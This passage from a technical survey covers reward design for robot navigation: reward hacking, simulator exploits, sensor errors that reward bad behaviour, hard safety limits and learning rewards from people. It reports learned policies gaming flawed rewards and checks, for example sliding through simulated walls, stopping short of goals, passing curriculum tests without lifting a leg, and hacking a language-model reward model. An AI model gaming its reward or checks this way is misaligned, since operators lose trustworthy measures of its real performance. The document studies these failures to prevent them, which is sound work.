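Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time across state-action pairs. It equals the sum of p²/q over all pairs, minus 1, where p and q are the shares of discounted time that the new and reference policies spend on a given pair.

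Suppose r is 0.8 and the reference policy spends 1% of its time squeezing past people. If the new policy spends 4% of its time doing this and divides the rest as before, χ² is about 0.09, and the bound guarantees an improvement once the proxy gain exceeds 0.18 standard deviations. If it spends 20%, χ² is about 3.6 and the proxy gain has to exceed 1.15 standard deviations. If the new policy squeezes past people and the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

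The penalty compares the time that policies spend in each situation because similar actions can lead to very different places. If a robot heads 2° further left, each action barely changes, but after 20 m of corridor the robot is 0.7 m off its line. Language-model training commonly penalises changes in the probabilities of individual actions instead, which is easier to implement. In the glucose simulation below, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

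The next table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The penalty in the fourth column is the one in the bound.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
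| Tomato watering on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the reference policy every time, and the penalty prevented this. The penalised policy closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% for pandemic rules. These figures are optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. An operator without access to the true reward would have to find that strength through trials judged by a task metric.

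The same drawback applies when a robot is supposed to improve on its teacher. The racing car in *FastRLAP* improved by driving much faster than in its slow demonstration lap. A penalty for leaving the conditions of that lap would have discouraged the high speeds the engineers wanted. Similarly, if the delivery robot's reference policy never uses the service passage, the penalty discourages that route even if it is better. The operator can reduce this problem with a reference policy that drives at varied speeds and takes several routes, provided all of them are acceptable.

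### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), wrote flawed rewards for several simulated tasks and found that more capable agents exploited them more. In some cases the true reward initially rose with the flawed one, then abruptly collapsed while the flawed one kept rising. According to Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurred in five of the study's nine settings, so a flawed reward did not always lead to it. They also describe an algorithm for a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

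These results are several years old and come from simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and found hacking in all three, but they did not vary the agent's capability, so they did not retest the main finding. In a separate language-model experiment, they used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train on the large model for comparison because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation pressure.

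For a physical robot, the sudden collapses matter more than the exact trend. If the true reward can rise for a long time before it falls, a good result after two hours of practice is weak evidence that the result will still be good after twenty.

### Terrain missing from the designer's scenarios

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer expects a robot to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. A robot that follows this reward literally may drive straight into lava, which she did not anticipate.

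The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the scenarios they have in mind. In the model, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as metres driven on each terrain. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write the proxy w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w · φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals that the robot would collect in the designer's scenarios if it followed the proxy. A larger β represents a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this model into a probability for each possible set of true weights.

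In scenarios without lava, the total for lava is zero whichever proxy the designer writes, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the probability. The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass from the written reward, but it remains exactly as uncertain about lava as before, even if that reward gives lava a weight of zero.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the delivery robot's designer never considered wet floors. The robot loses 1 point for each metre it drives, and it assigns equal probability to a metre of wet floor being worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The direct route is 5 m long, including 2 m of wet floor, and a dry detour is 8 m long.

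| Route | Wet floor worth −10 | Worth 0 | Worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 2 m wet | −25 | −5 | 15 | −5 | −25 |
| Dry detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives across the wet floor, while a risk-averse robot compares the worst case for each route and takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the risk-averse planning rule.

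The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a smooth new floor that shortens the trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this limitation and suggest that the robot ask the designer about anything unfamiliar. The planner's reference point also affects how cautious the robot is. If every candidate reward gives the starting position a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In their tests, comparing routes with typical behaviour in the training scenarios worked better.

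The tests used small grid maps. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava. In simple versions where the robot could sense each type of terrain directly, the method reliably avoided the lava. It also helped with a form of gaming in which two sensors agreed in training but disagreed on new terrain, where only one of them indicated the target. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

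In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the designer fitted the reward directly to these measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which discarded the evidence that the terrain was new. A camera network that outputs only the labels "dry floor", "wall" or "person" would create the same problem in a lobby. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the given features, and it must solve planning problems while computing the probabilities. Both are serious obstacles for a camera-guided robot among people.

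### Exploiting a simulator

A policy can also score highly because of errors in the simulator rather than in the reward. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine navigation policies in the Habitat simulator, each for 500 million steps, and tested them on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They ran the tests in a 6.5 by 10 m room with three layouts of cardboard obstacles, then scanned the room and ran the same trips in a virtual copy.

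When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, whereas bump sensors on the real robot stop the wheels on contact. The policies learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line between the robot's start and end positions, even when that line went through the wall, so some paths appeared shorter than the shortest possible one.

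The operator would have been happy with a robot that reached its goal this quickly, but the behaviour was physically impossible, so the researchers corrected the simulator by turning sliding off. Gaming usually requires changing the reward instead, because a real robot can carry out the unwanted behaviour. Running a policy on hardware and computing the same reward there helps to distinguish gaming from simulator errors. If the reward stays high while the task metric is poor, the problem is in the reward. If both fall, the simulator is a likely cause.

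With sliding on, the policies' success rates in simulation had a correlation of only 0.18 with their success rates in the real room, partly because nearly all of them succeeded almost every time in simulation. Turning sliding off during testing made the simulator much better at predicting real results, raising the correlation to 0.84 without changing the policies.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on the real robot, but their averages are less extreme. In the next table, a failed trip scores 0, a successful trip by the shortest path scores 1, and a longer successful trip scores in between.

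| Sliding during training | Real room | Virtual copy, sliding on | Virtual copy, sliding off | Other scanned buildings, sliding on | Other scanned buildings, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On (3 policies) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Off (6 policies) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

In the real room, the three policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average than the other six. The six had also trained with simulated movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The room was also easy. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that it had large boxes, an even floor and no doors or other bottlenecks. In the more cluttered scanned buildings, turning sliding off cut the three policies' score by almost half, compared with just over a quarter for the others. A dependence on sliding can therefore go unnoticed in a simple test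 room and become a problem in a furnished building.

*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted the correction, turning sliding off so that its agents could not cheat in this way. It also counted an episode as a failure after 40 collisions.

### The Roomba that drove backwards

Training on a physical robot rules out simulator exploits, but the robot can still game its reward. In a popular example, the reward for a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, encouraged speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba supposedly learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The story appears in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a collection that accepts submissions from readers. Its source is a short first-person account by somebody who had connected a neural network to the vacuum cleaner.

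The mechanism is plausible, but the account gives no data and does not describe the network or the training. As an anecdote, it can't show how often real robots game their rewards.

In a similar published case from 2004, engineers rewarded a Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path. Its only actions were forward, left and right, so they expected it to follow the path around the bends. Instead, the robot zigzagged slowly backwards by alternating turns, and collected reward by going over the first straight stretch repeatedly. The engineers fixed this by adding a reward for moving forward.

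### Proxy divergence in a simulated humanoid

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) argues that the reward is only one of several proxies used in robot training. Others include tests that decide when a task gets harder, evaluation scores and reference movements. The evidence comes from training a simulated humanoid to walk, which took 13,500 iterations on a laptop. One person ran the study with a single random seed and no physical robot, so it gives worked examples of faults but does not estimate how common they are.

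The first fault was that the humanoid crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. Under that command, the reward for a speed of v metres per second was exp(−v²/0.25), which is 1 at rest and still 0.85 at 0.2 m/s. The curve is flat at the top, so a very slow movement loses almost no reward. If drifting forward makes balancing easier, and this is worth 0.5 points per m/s, the best speed is about 0.06 m/s instead of zero. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 points per m/s, which outweighs such a benefit at any speed, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. A delivery robot waiting behind somebody at the desk could creep forward for the same reason.

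In the second fault, the humanoid walked with its waist twisted to the 45° limit at every step. Bora had removed the penalty on waist rotation because the settings came from a robot that turns differently. The twisted policy had a logged reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, while the corrected policy had a logged reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The two reward totals probably include different terms, so comparing them means little. The lower fall rate is more worrying, because an engineer who watched only the logs would have chosen the twisted policy.

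A third proxy controlled when a leg-lifting exercise became harder. It averaged the tracking error over all joints and the whole movement, and increased the difficulty if the average was below 0.25 radians. The hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by about 1.03 radians (59°). With ten joints and a miss lasting 30% of the movement, that adds only 1.03 × 0.3/10 ≈ 0.03 radians to the average. The humanoid passed every check while keeping both feet on the floor. Bora recommends testing the largest error as well as the outcome itself, such as whether the lifted foot still carries weight. It also recommends recording how often a test blocks an increase in difficulty, which this test never did.

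Evaluation can also go wrong without any gaming. In one test, all the simulated robots started walking at the same moment and were pushed at the same point in their stride. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over 50%. Testing more robots would not have corrected the error, because they would all have been pushed at that same point. After Bora randomised the timing and averaged over four directions, the fall rate while walking rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s.

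## Measuring the reward with the robot's own sensors

A physical robot has to estimate its position and its distance from people. A reward formula that ranks trips exactly as the operator would when given the true values can therefore rank them differently when given the robot's estimates. If some behaviour causes sensor errors that raise the reward, training will reinforce that behaviour, which is another form of gaming.

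### What each sensor gets wrong

| Reward term | Usual source | Typical error | Behaviour the error rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Wheel rotation, camera-based motion tracking, or laser scans compared with a map | Wheels slip and the position estimate drifts | Spinning the wheels against an obstacle |
| Arrival | Position estimate, or a camera view that resembles the goal | The estimate is a metre out, or two corridors look alike | Stopping short or in the wrong corridor |
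| Collision | Bumper switch, or a spike in acceleration | Soft contact stays below the threshold | Nudging people aside gently |
| Nearness to people | Laser scan, or a camera with a person detector and a depth estimate | The detector misses people who are seated or partly hidden | Passing close to the people it misses |
| Smoothness | Motor commands, or an accelerometer | Commands differ from the actual motion, and vibration looks like jerky driving | Steady commands that still produce jerky motion, or detours around harmless rough floor |

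Random errors in the progress term slow learning, but they don't favour a different route. If the reward is the drop in estimated distance to the desk, the reward at each step is the true progress plus eₜ − eₜ₊₁, where eₜ is the error in the estimate at step t. Without discounting, the errors cancel over the trip as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, and only e₀ − e_T remains.

Errors that depend on the robot's behaviour are more serious. If the delivery robot presses against a heavy chair on a polished floor with its wheels turning at 1 m/s, the wheel sensors record 0.1 m of progress per step. After 30 seconds the robot has earned the progress reward for the whole 30 m trip without moving. A laser scan may later correct the estimated position by 30 m. This correction cancels the earned reward if the reward is the change in estimated distance to the goal, but not if the reward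 is wheel speed towards the goal or if the program discards sudden jumps as faulty readings.

Even random noise can change the best behaviour when the reward depends on a threshold. Suppose a robot counts as having arrived at a desk when its estimated distance is below 0.5 m, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A robot waiting 0.8 m away has about a 7% chance of passing each check. With independent errors and ten checks a second, it passes at least once within three seconds 87% of the time, so it can learn to stop short and wait. Requiring several successive readings below the threshold makes this much harder, but the requirement helps less when errors persist from one reading to the next, as real position errors often do.

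Collision thresholds have a similar effect. A robot that stops from 1 m/s in 0.05 seconds decelerates at 20 m/s², whereas one that stops from 0.2 m/s in 0.1 seconds decelerates at only 2 m/s². With a threshold of 10 m/s², the reward penalises only the first contact, so the robot may learn to touch people more slowly but not to avoid touching them.

When a reward penalizes nearness to people, the problem is often that the robot fails to detect someone and so receives no penalty. If a detector finds 95% of standing visitors but only 60% of seated ones, the average penalty for passing close to a seated visitor is 37% lower than for a standing one, and the robot learns to prefer routes past the chairs. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement-learning methods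 for navigation often assume the robot has people's positions and speeds. The paper's own policy takes raw laser scans as input and learns to estimate people's states, with uncertainty, while it learns to drive.

### Learning to drive near people

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, trained a camera-guided wheeled robot in busy parts of an office building. Its reward is

r = v · ĝ + C_s + C_d

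Here v contains the forward and turning speeds that the policy commands, and ĝ is the direction of the next subgoal. C_s is −0.3 if the bumper registers a collision or the measured acceleration shows that the floor is uneven, and 0 otherwise. C_d is −0.1 if the nearest person is less than 1 m from the robot's centre. The robot estimates that distance by picking out people in the camera image and predicting depth from the same image. The researchers did not tune the three penalties.

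The progress term uses commanded speeds, so slipping wheels can't inflate it, but it also doesn't fall when an obstacle holds the robot still. The classical planner in the same study could command up to 0.5 m/s. At that speed, and if ĝ has length 1, a robot pushing straight at an obstacle with its bumper pressed would earn 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per step, more than it would earn by standing still. The trained policy also maximised an older objective that discourages pushing by penalising predicted collisions, and a person could take over by remote control. Computing the progress term from measured motion would remove the loophole but bring back the errors of the position estimate.

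The penalty for closeness applies at every step, so a quick pass incurs a smaller total penalty than a slow one. At 0.5 m/s towards the subgoal, the robot still earns 0.4 per step while it is too close to somebody. This fits the behaviour that Hirose and colleagues describe, in which their robot comes close to people as it passes them, but only briefly. Many people would prefer this to a robot that gets stuck in front of them, but the reward doesn't distinguish a considerate pass from a startling one.

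The robot began with a policy trained on 80 hours of recordings containing more than 4,000 encounters with people. The researchers then let it drive loops in a café area, an entrance hall and an office with narrow corridors, and stopped training in each place after 15 laps or two hours. During these laps, the policy maximised the older objective plus a learned correction for what that objective left out. The correction started near zero, so the robot's first laps were about as good as its previous driving.

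For the tests, participants walked along prescribed paths while the robot drove five laps in each area. The figures below are averages per lap.

| Method | Seconds too close to people | Collisions with people | Collisions with small objects | Seconds on uneven floor | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 21.5 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 10.2 | 0.73 |
| Learned correction added to each command | 28.7 | 3.20 | 4.33 | 8.1 | 2.07 |
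| Older objective only, with further training | 18.0 | 0.80 | 2.67 | 3.6 | 0.73 |
| Hirose and colleagues | 8.0 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 3.1 | 0.27 |

The new method averaged the equivalent of three collisions with people over 15 laps, compared with 12 for the older objective, though even three would be far too many in a hospital lobby. The older objective predicted collisions from estimated positions. Hirose and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the bumper, which detects collisions more accurately. The bump penalty seems to have mattered less, because the policy trained without it spent only half a second longer per lap on uneven floor.

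Twelve people also walked near the robot as they liked and answered nine questions about its behaviour, without knowing which method was in control. The new method scored better overall, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the questions. This is useful evidence because the participants' opinions didn't depend on the sensors that supplied the reward. However, they were all students, visiting scholars or staff at one university, so they may not represent visitors who have never encountered a robot.

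The learning method mattered as well as the reward. In the café area, Hirose and colleagues used the same reward with an adapted version of the algorithm behind *FastRLAP*, the racing-car system. This version learned its policy from scratch on top of a pretrained image network. After the same amount of training, it needed ten interventions per lap, while the new method needed 0.6.

The two-hour limit also leaves out much of the work. People first had to drive each loop by remote control to record the subgoals, and they had to intervene during the early laps, although interventions had fallen almost to zero by lap 15. The researchers could find the right balance between the older objective and the learned correction only by trial and error on the robot. Searching for good settings took 50 hours of driving in the café area alone. When they added the data from those hours to the training set,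 interventions there fell from 0.6 to 0.2 per lap.

### Matching a picture of the goal

A robot can also judge progress by comparing what it sees with a picture of its destination. In *AllDayNav* (2026), Yin, Liang and colleagues use this comparison to let a robot practise in a new building without human scoring. The robot collects pictures as it explores, and a vision-language model writes a description of each picture. The model then invents instructions such as "find the coffee machine" and selects a goal picture for each. A fixed network turns the current view and the goal picture into lists of numbers, e_t and e_g, and the program calculates how similar they are:

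sim = (e_t · e_g) / (‖e_t‖ ‖e_g‖)

The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The reward combines four terms:

- 10 points if the robot stops where the similarity is at least 0.75
- 2 points the first time in a trip that the similarity passes 0.5, and again for 0.6 and 0.7
- −0.01 at every step
- −0.1 whenever the system detects a collision

In simulation, the policy reached success rates of 96% to 99% in five unfamiliar buildings. Versions with a different memory or learning method reached 82% to 94%, and a system that plans with a structured map reached 75% to 77%. In one very large building, success levelled off at about 75%.

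The real-world tests used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in three places. In each, the robot attempted 100 instructions that it had not practised.

| Place | Success before practice | Success after practice | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 58% | 96% | 180 | 97 |
| Living room | 60% | 97% | 212 | 90 |
| Home | 49% | 87% | 232 | 118 |

Yin and colleagues compared the method with competing methods only in simulation. They don't report the hours of real practice. If each step lasts a fifth of a second, the published step counts imply that the four rounds of testing in each place took between three and four hours of driving, excluding practice. The robot sent its camera images over a 5G link to a remote server with an H100 data-centre processor, so most of the computation took place off the robot.

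A more basic weakness is that the success rates depend on the reward model itself. A trip counts as successful if the robot stops within 300 steps and the reward model gives it a positive reward, so the test can't reveal cases in which the reward is wrong about whether the robot has arrived. Yin and colleagues write that they checked the 0.75 threshold against human judgements of arrival but report no figures. The human ratings they do report come from one simulated building and show that most goal pictures matched the instructions, not whether the robot had arrived.

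Two corridors that look alike could easily cause such an error. The robot's memory treats any two pictures with a similarity above 0.7 as the same scene and keeps only one of them. If the ends of two corridors have a similarity of 0.8, the memory holds a single picture for both, and stopping at either end earns the 10 points. The robot would learn to go to the nearer one, and the test would record a success. The same error can occur when the memory has no suitable picture and the program takes one from the internet. The robot can then earn full reward at any place that resembles the downloaded picture. These are predictions based on the published thresholds, since the experiments did not test places that look alike.

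The reward also leaves out much of what the delivery robot's operator wants, with no terms for closeness to people, blocked doorways, wet floors or jerky movement. Until the view begins to resemble the goal, the only signals are the step and collision penalties, so the reward is sparse for much of a long trip. The collision penalty is also too small to deter every collision. With the published discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step sooner is worth up to 0.11 points, slightly more than the 0.1 penalty, so a collision that saves one step raises the return if it happens within about nine steps of arrival.

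The real robot used a laser scanner to avoid obstacles, separately from the reward, and this probably prevented many such bumps. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's exploration has no explicit constraint for safety-critical settings.

### Footfalls that inflate the velocity reading

When a legged robot hits the ground hard, the impact can overload its accelerometers and make the robot appear to be moving faster than it is. If the reward includes measured speed, stamping earns more reward, so the robot learns to stamp more. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) simulates a simplified version of this problem.

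They started with Ant, a standard simulated four-legged robot. Its normal reward encourages forward speed and a healthy posture and penalises effort and contact forces. They added a bonus of ten times the total contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, rather than simulating an accelerometer. Taken literally, this bonus is at least 4,000 points per step, while forward motion at the threshold speed earns only a few. The task metric was the reward without the bonus.

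The baseline algorithm, TD3, scored lower on the task metric when trained on the corrupted reward than when trained on the clean one. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking hard impacts produced unstable gaits.

Their remedy is to check surprising experiences before the robot learns from them. First, the robot moves at random, which hardly ever produces enough speed and force to trigger the bonus. A reward model trained on this data learns to predict normal rewards. Later, if an observed reward differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both policies and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates. If the policy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode. Otherwise, the robot learns from it.

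With this check, the learner scored close to the one trained on the clean reward, as measured by the task metric. A simpler method did about as well on Ant. It stopped updating the reward model after the random phase, trained the policy on the model's predictions and used every experience without filtering. On average, it matched clean-reward training in five of the study's seven tasks, including Ant, but in one Ant run the policy exploited errors in the fixed model and its true performance collapsed. The results therefore support training on a reward model fitted to clean data, but they add little evidence that this sensor fault requires the more elaborate check.

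The check would also be hard to run on a physical robot. For Ant, it ran the two candidate policies in the simulator, whereas a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings. Training took about three times as long, and every rejected experience restarted the episode, which on hardware might mean carrying the robot back to its starting point. The method also depends on the fault being rare at first. If the delivery robot's wheels slip on a polished floor from the first minute, the reward model learns to treat slipping as ordinary progress, and the method never flags it. Opryshko and colleagues note the same limitation for any reward fault the model has already learned to value.

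### Instruments used only in training

The robot needs its reward only while it is learning, so engineers can measure the reward with equipment they remove afterwards, even if the finished policy has to work from the robot's own camera and laser. In the delivery robot's lobby, ceiling cameras could measure its distance from visitors, and a pressure-sensitive cover could register contact too light for the bumper to detect.

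Hirose and colleagues used a modest version of this idea. Their robot tracked its position with a camera, but shaky movement and plain walls made the position estimate drift, and each battery change reset the frame of reference. They placed a printed marker every 15 m along the route. Whenever the robot saw one, the program corrected the position estimate it used to calculate the direction of the next subgoal. In the tests, the robot also used the markers to select its goal pictures, though the researchers say other ways of finding its position would also work for this.

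External instruments also have blind spots. If the ceiling cameras can't see behind a pillar, the penalty for closeness disappears there, and the robot may learn to squeeze past people in that spot. Leaving those steps out of the training data is safer than recording a penalty of zero for them. A policy also can't respond to something the robot's sensors can't detect. With moisture sensors in the floor, the reward could penalise every metre the robot travels on wet floor, but a robot that can't tell wet tiles from dry ones would learn only to avoid the places that are often wet.

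Even if ceiling cameras didn't supply the reward, the operator could use them to film a sample of trips and compare the contacts in the recordings with those the bumper registered. This comparison has to continue during training, because a sensor that was accurate for the first policy may be much less accurate for a later one. If the bumper's count falls from ten to two per hundred trips while the cameras still show ten, the robot has learned to touch people in ways that the bumper misses.

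### Limits outside the reward

Some behaviour is too dangerous to discourage with only a penalty, and needs a hard limit, such as a speed cap, that blocks or changes a command before it reaches the motors. Van Der Meer and colleagues design the policy so that it can output only commands the robot can physically follow, and add fixed bounds for safety. They tested their system in simulation and on a real wheeled robot.

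For the delivery robot, a useful limit would tie its speed to the free space ahead. If it needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², it travels 0.8 m before stopping from 1 m/s, but less than 0.3 m from 0.5 m/s. Somebody walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.8 m in the time it takes to stop from the higher speed and 1.1 m from the lower one. The robot would have to start reacting when the person is about 2.6 m away at full speed and 1.4 m away at half speed. Somebody could still walk into the robot after it had stopped.

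A hard limit also depends on sensors. A laser scanner near the floor can miss a table top, and Hirose and colleagues describe glass walls and thin chair legs as difficult to detect. If the limit and the reward both rely on the same scanner, one fault can disable the limit and leave the resulting collision out of the reward. Using separate sensors makes that less likely.

Limits also affect what the robot learns. If an automatic brake stops the robot before every contact, the robot never receives a collision penalty and may learn to drive straight at people, relying on the brake to stop it. The collision count may look safe, but people would still find this behavior alarming, and the policy would be dangerous if the brake failed or somebody later relaxed its settings. The operator can discourage this by subtracting reward each time the brake takes over. The training log should also record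 both the command the policy chose and the command the motors carried out, because otherwise the algorithm may attribute the brake's safe stop to the policy's command.

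## Learning the reward from operators

The delivery robot's operator can tell at a glance that the robot has startled somebody, but would struggle to define "startled" in terms of laser readings. Learning the reward from people makes that definition unnecessary. A person shows the robot what to do, judges what it has done or takes over when it goes wrong, and a program fits a reward function to this evidence. The fitted function can then score every step, including steps nobody has looked at.

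### What each signal reveals and costs

| Signal | What it reveals | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a person drives the robot | One acceptable way to act in each situation | Skilled driving time | How much worse the alternatives are |
| Comparison: a person picks the better of two trips or paths | The order of two options, which may both be bad | Many short judgements | Anything that no pair contains |
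| Intervention: a person takes over from the robot | Where the current policy becomes unacceptable | Constant attention while the robot drives | Whether the rest of the driving was good or merely tolerable |

People find a single comparison easy, but training takes many of them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that a large earlier study on Atari games needed more than 5,500 comparisons for each policy. It also reports that most robotics research on comparisons saves money by taking the answers from a known reward function instead of people. Such tests don't show whether a receptionist's answers would be consistent enough.

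Interventions cost little extra if a safety monitor already walks beside the robot.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Instead of finding the best behaviour for a given reward function, inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced, assumes that the behaviour it is given is optimal and infers the reward function behind it.

More than one reward can explain the same demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two rewards that differ in an important way may also both fit the demonstrations, because the demonstrator never faced a choice that would distinguish them.

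Suppose the operator drives the delivery robot on a 40-second detour instead of taking a 30-second route through a group of visitors. If each step costs 1 point, the demonstration implies that the penalty for going through the group is more than 100 points. Penalties of 150 and 5,000 fit the demonstration equally well. If furniture later stretches the detour to 60 seconds, the robot will go through the group with a penalty of 150 but take the detour with a penalty of 5,000.

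*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits leads to the same outcome in the intended use. In the example, that holds only while the detour stays short.

Researchers can learn more from demonstrations by assuming that people sometimes choose the worse option, with a probability that falls as the difference in return grows. How often the operator takes the detour then gives some information about the size of the penalty. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a common response to the problem is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. If those assumptions are wrong, the resulting reward may be wrong too.

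Comparisons also need a model of how people choose. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, says that a person prefers trip A to trip B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the return. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

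This model can mislead when outcomes are uncertain. In a simulation of robots among pedestrians, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) generated 50 possible outcomes for each robot action and had artificial teachers choose between actions. Some teachers judged by the average outcome, while others followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people give extra weight to losses and rare events. The learned reward led to better choices when the learner assumed the kind of teacher that had given the answers. So if a program treats every answer as a judgement about averages, it may learn a distorted reward from an operator who dreads a one-in-a-thousand collision.

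### *HALO*: five questions about a camera image

*HALO* builds a navigation reward from camera images and yes-or-no answers. It uses 25 scenes (about 107,000 frames) from SCAND, a set of recordings of people driving robots around a university campus by remote control. It adds 116 scenes (about 33,000 frames) from a legged robot. About 100 of these are short runs that end before a collision or other unsafe behaviour, included because nearly all the SCAND recordings show successful driving.

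An annotator answers five questions about each scene: whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down, or speed up, and whether it is in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally. The answers carry over to the following frames until the annotator sees a meaningful change, such as a pedestrian stepping into view.

The program then picks a reference action, made up of a speed v* and a turning rate ω*. Normally this is what the human driver did. If the annotator has flagged danger, it is a correction, typically slower and with a sharp turn. Around the reference action, the program lays out a grid of five speeds and five turning rates, and gives each speed a Boltzmann score:

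P(v) ∝ exp(−|v − v*| / τ)

Turning rates get a similar score, and the program multiplies the two scores. The answers determine the temperature τ, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance from the reference. If the annotator favours one direction, that direction must receive at least 95% of the total score. This requires a different temperature on each side of the reference, since the formula is otherwise symmetrical.

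Suppose the driver went at 0.6 m/s and the annotator thinks the robot could slow down but should not speed up. With τ = 0.2 for slower speeds and 0.05 for faster ones, the ranking from best to worst is 0.6 m/s (score 0.72), 0.4 m/s (0.27) and 0.8 m/s (0.01).

The program also multiplies all the scores in a scene by a common factor. In a safe scene the factor is 1 plus the number of directions the annotator marked, and in a dangerous one it is negative. Taken literally, a negative factor leaves the correction at the top but reverses the order of the other actions, so those close to the correction rank below very different ones, which an annotator is unlikely to intend.

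A reward model now learns to reproduce the rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss. Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the actions, then the best of those left. If the model currently gives the three speeds rewards of 2, 1 and 0, in the order of the ranking, the probability of that ranking is

e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, 0.72. If the model had put the rewards in the wrong order, the probability would be 0.024 and the loss 3.72, so training would push the rewards towards the right order. Other terms in the loss keep the rewards of dissimilar actions apart and fit the size of the scores as well as their order.

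One ranking of 25 actions gives 300 pairwise comparisons, but a person answered only five questions to produce it. The rest of the ranking came from a formula that assumes actions become worse the further they are from the reference.

Which part of the image matters for the reward depends on the action. For each action, the program computes the path the robot would follow and projects it onto the camera image as a black-and-white mask. A small network turns the mask into a weight for each of 256 image patches. These weights multiply the output of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and a final network uses the result to produce the reward. A chair on the left should lower the reward for turning left and hardly affect the reward for turning right.

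Neither the questions nor the mask refers to the destination. To train a policy that goes anywhere, the researchers added two hand-written terms:

r = −(distance to goal)/5 − (heading error) + (learned reward)/5

They trained policies offline with this reward and tested them on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot that did not appear in the training data. The table gives success rates over ten trials in each place.

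| Method | Outdoor crossing | Pavement in low light | Corridor with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, offline policy | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Hand-written reward, same algorithm | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Classical planner using the learned reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Classical planner using a laser scanner | 80% | 100% | 0% |
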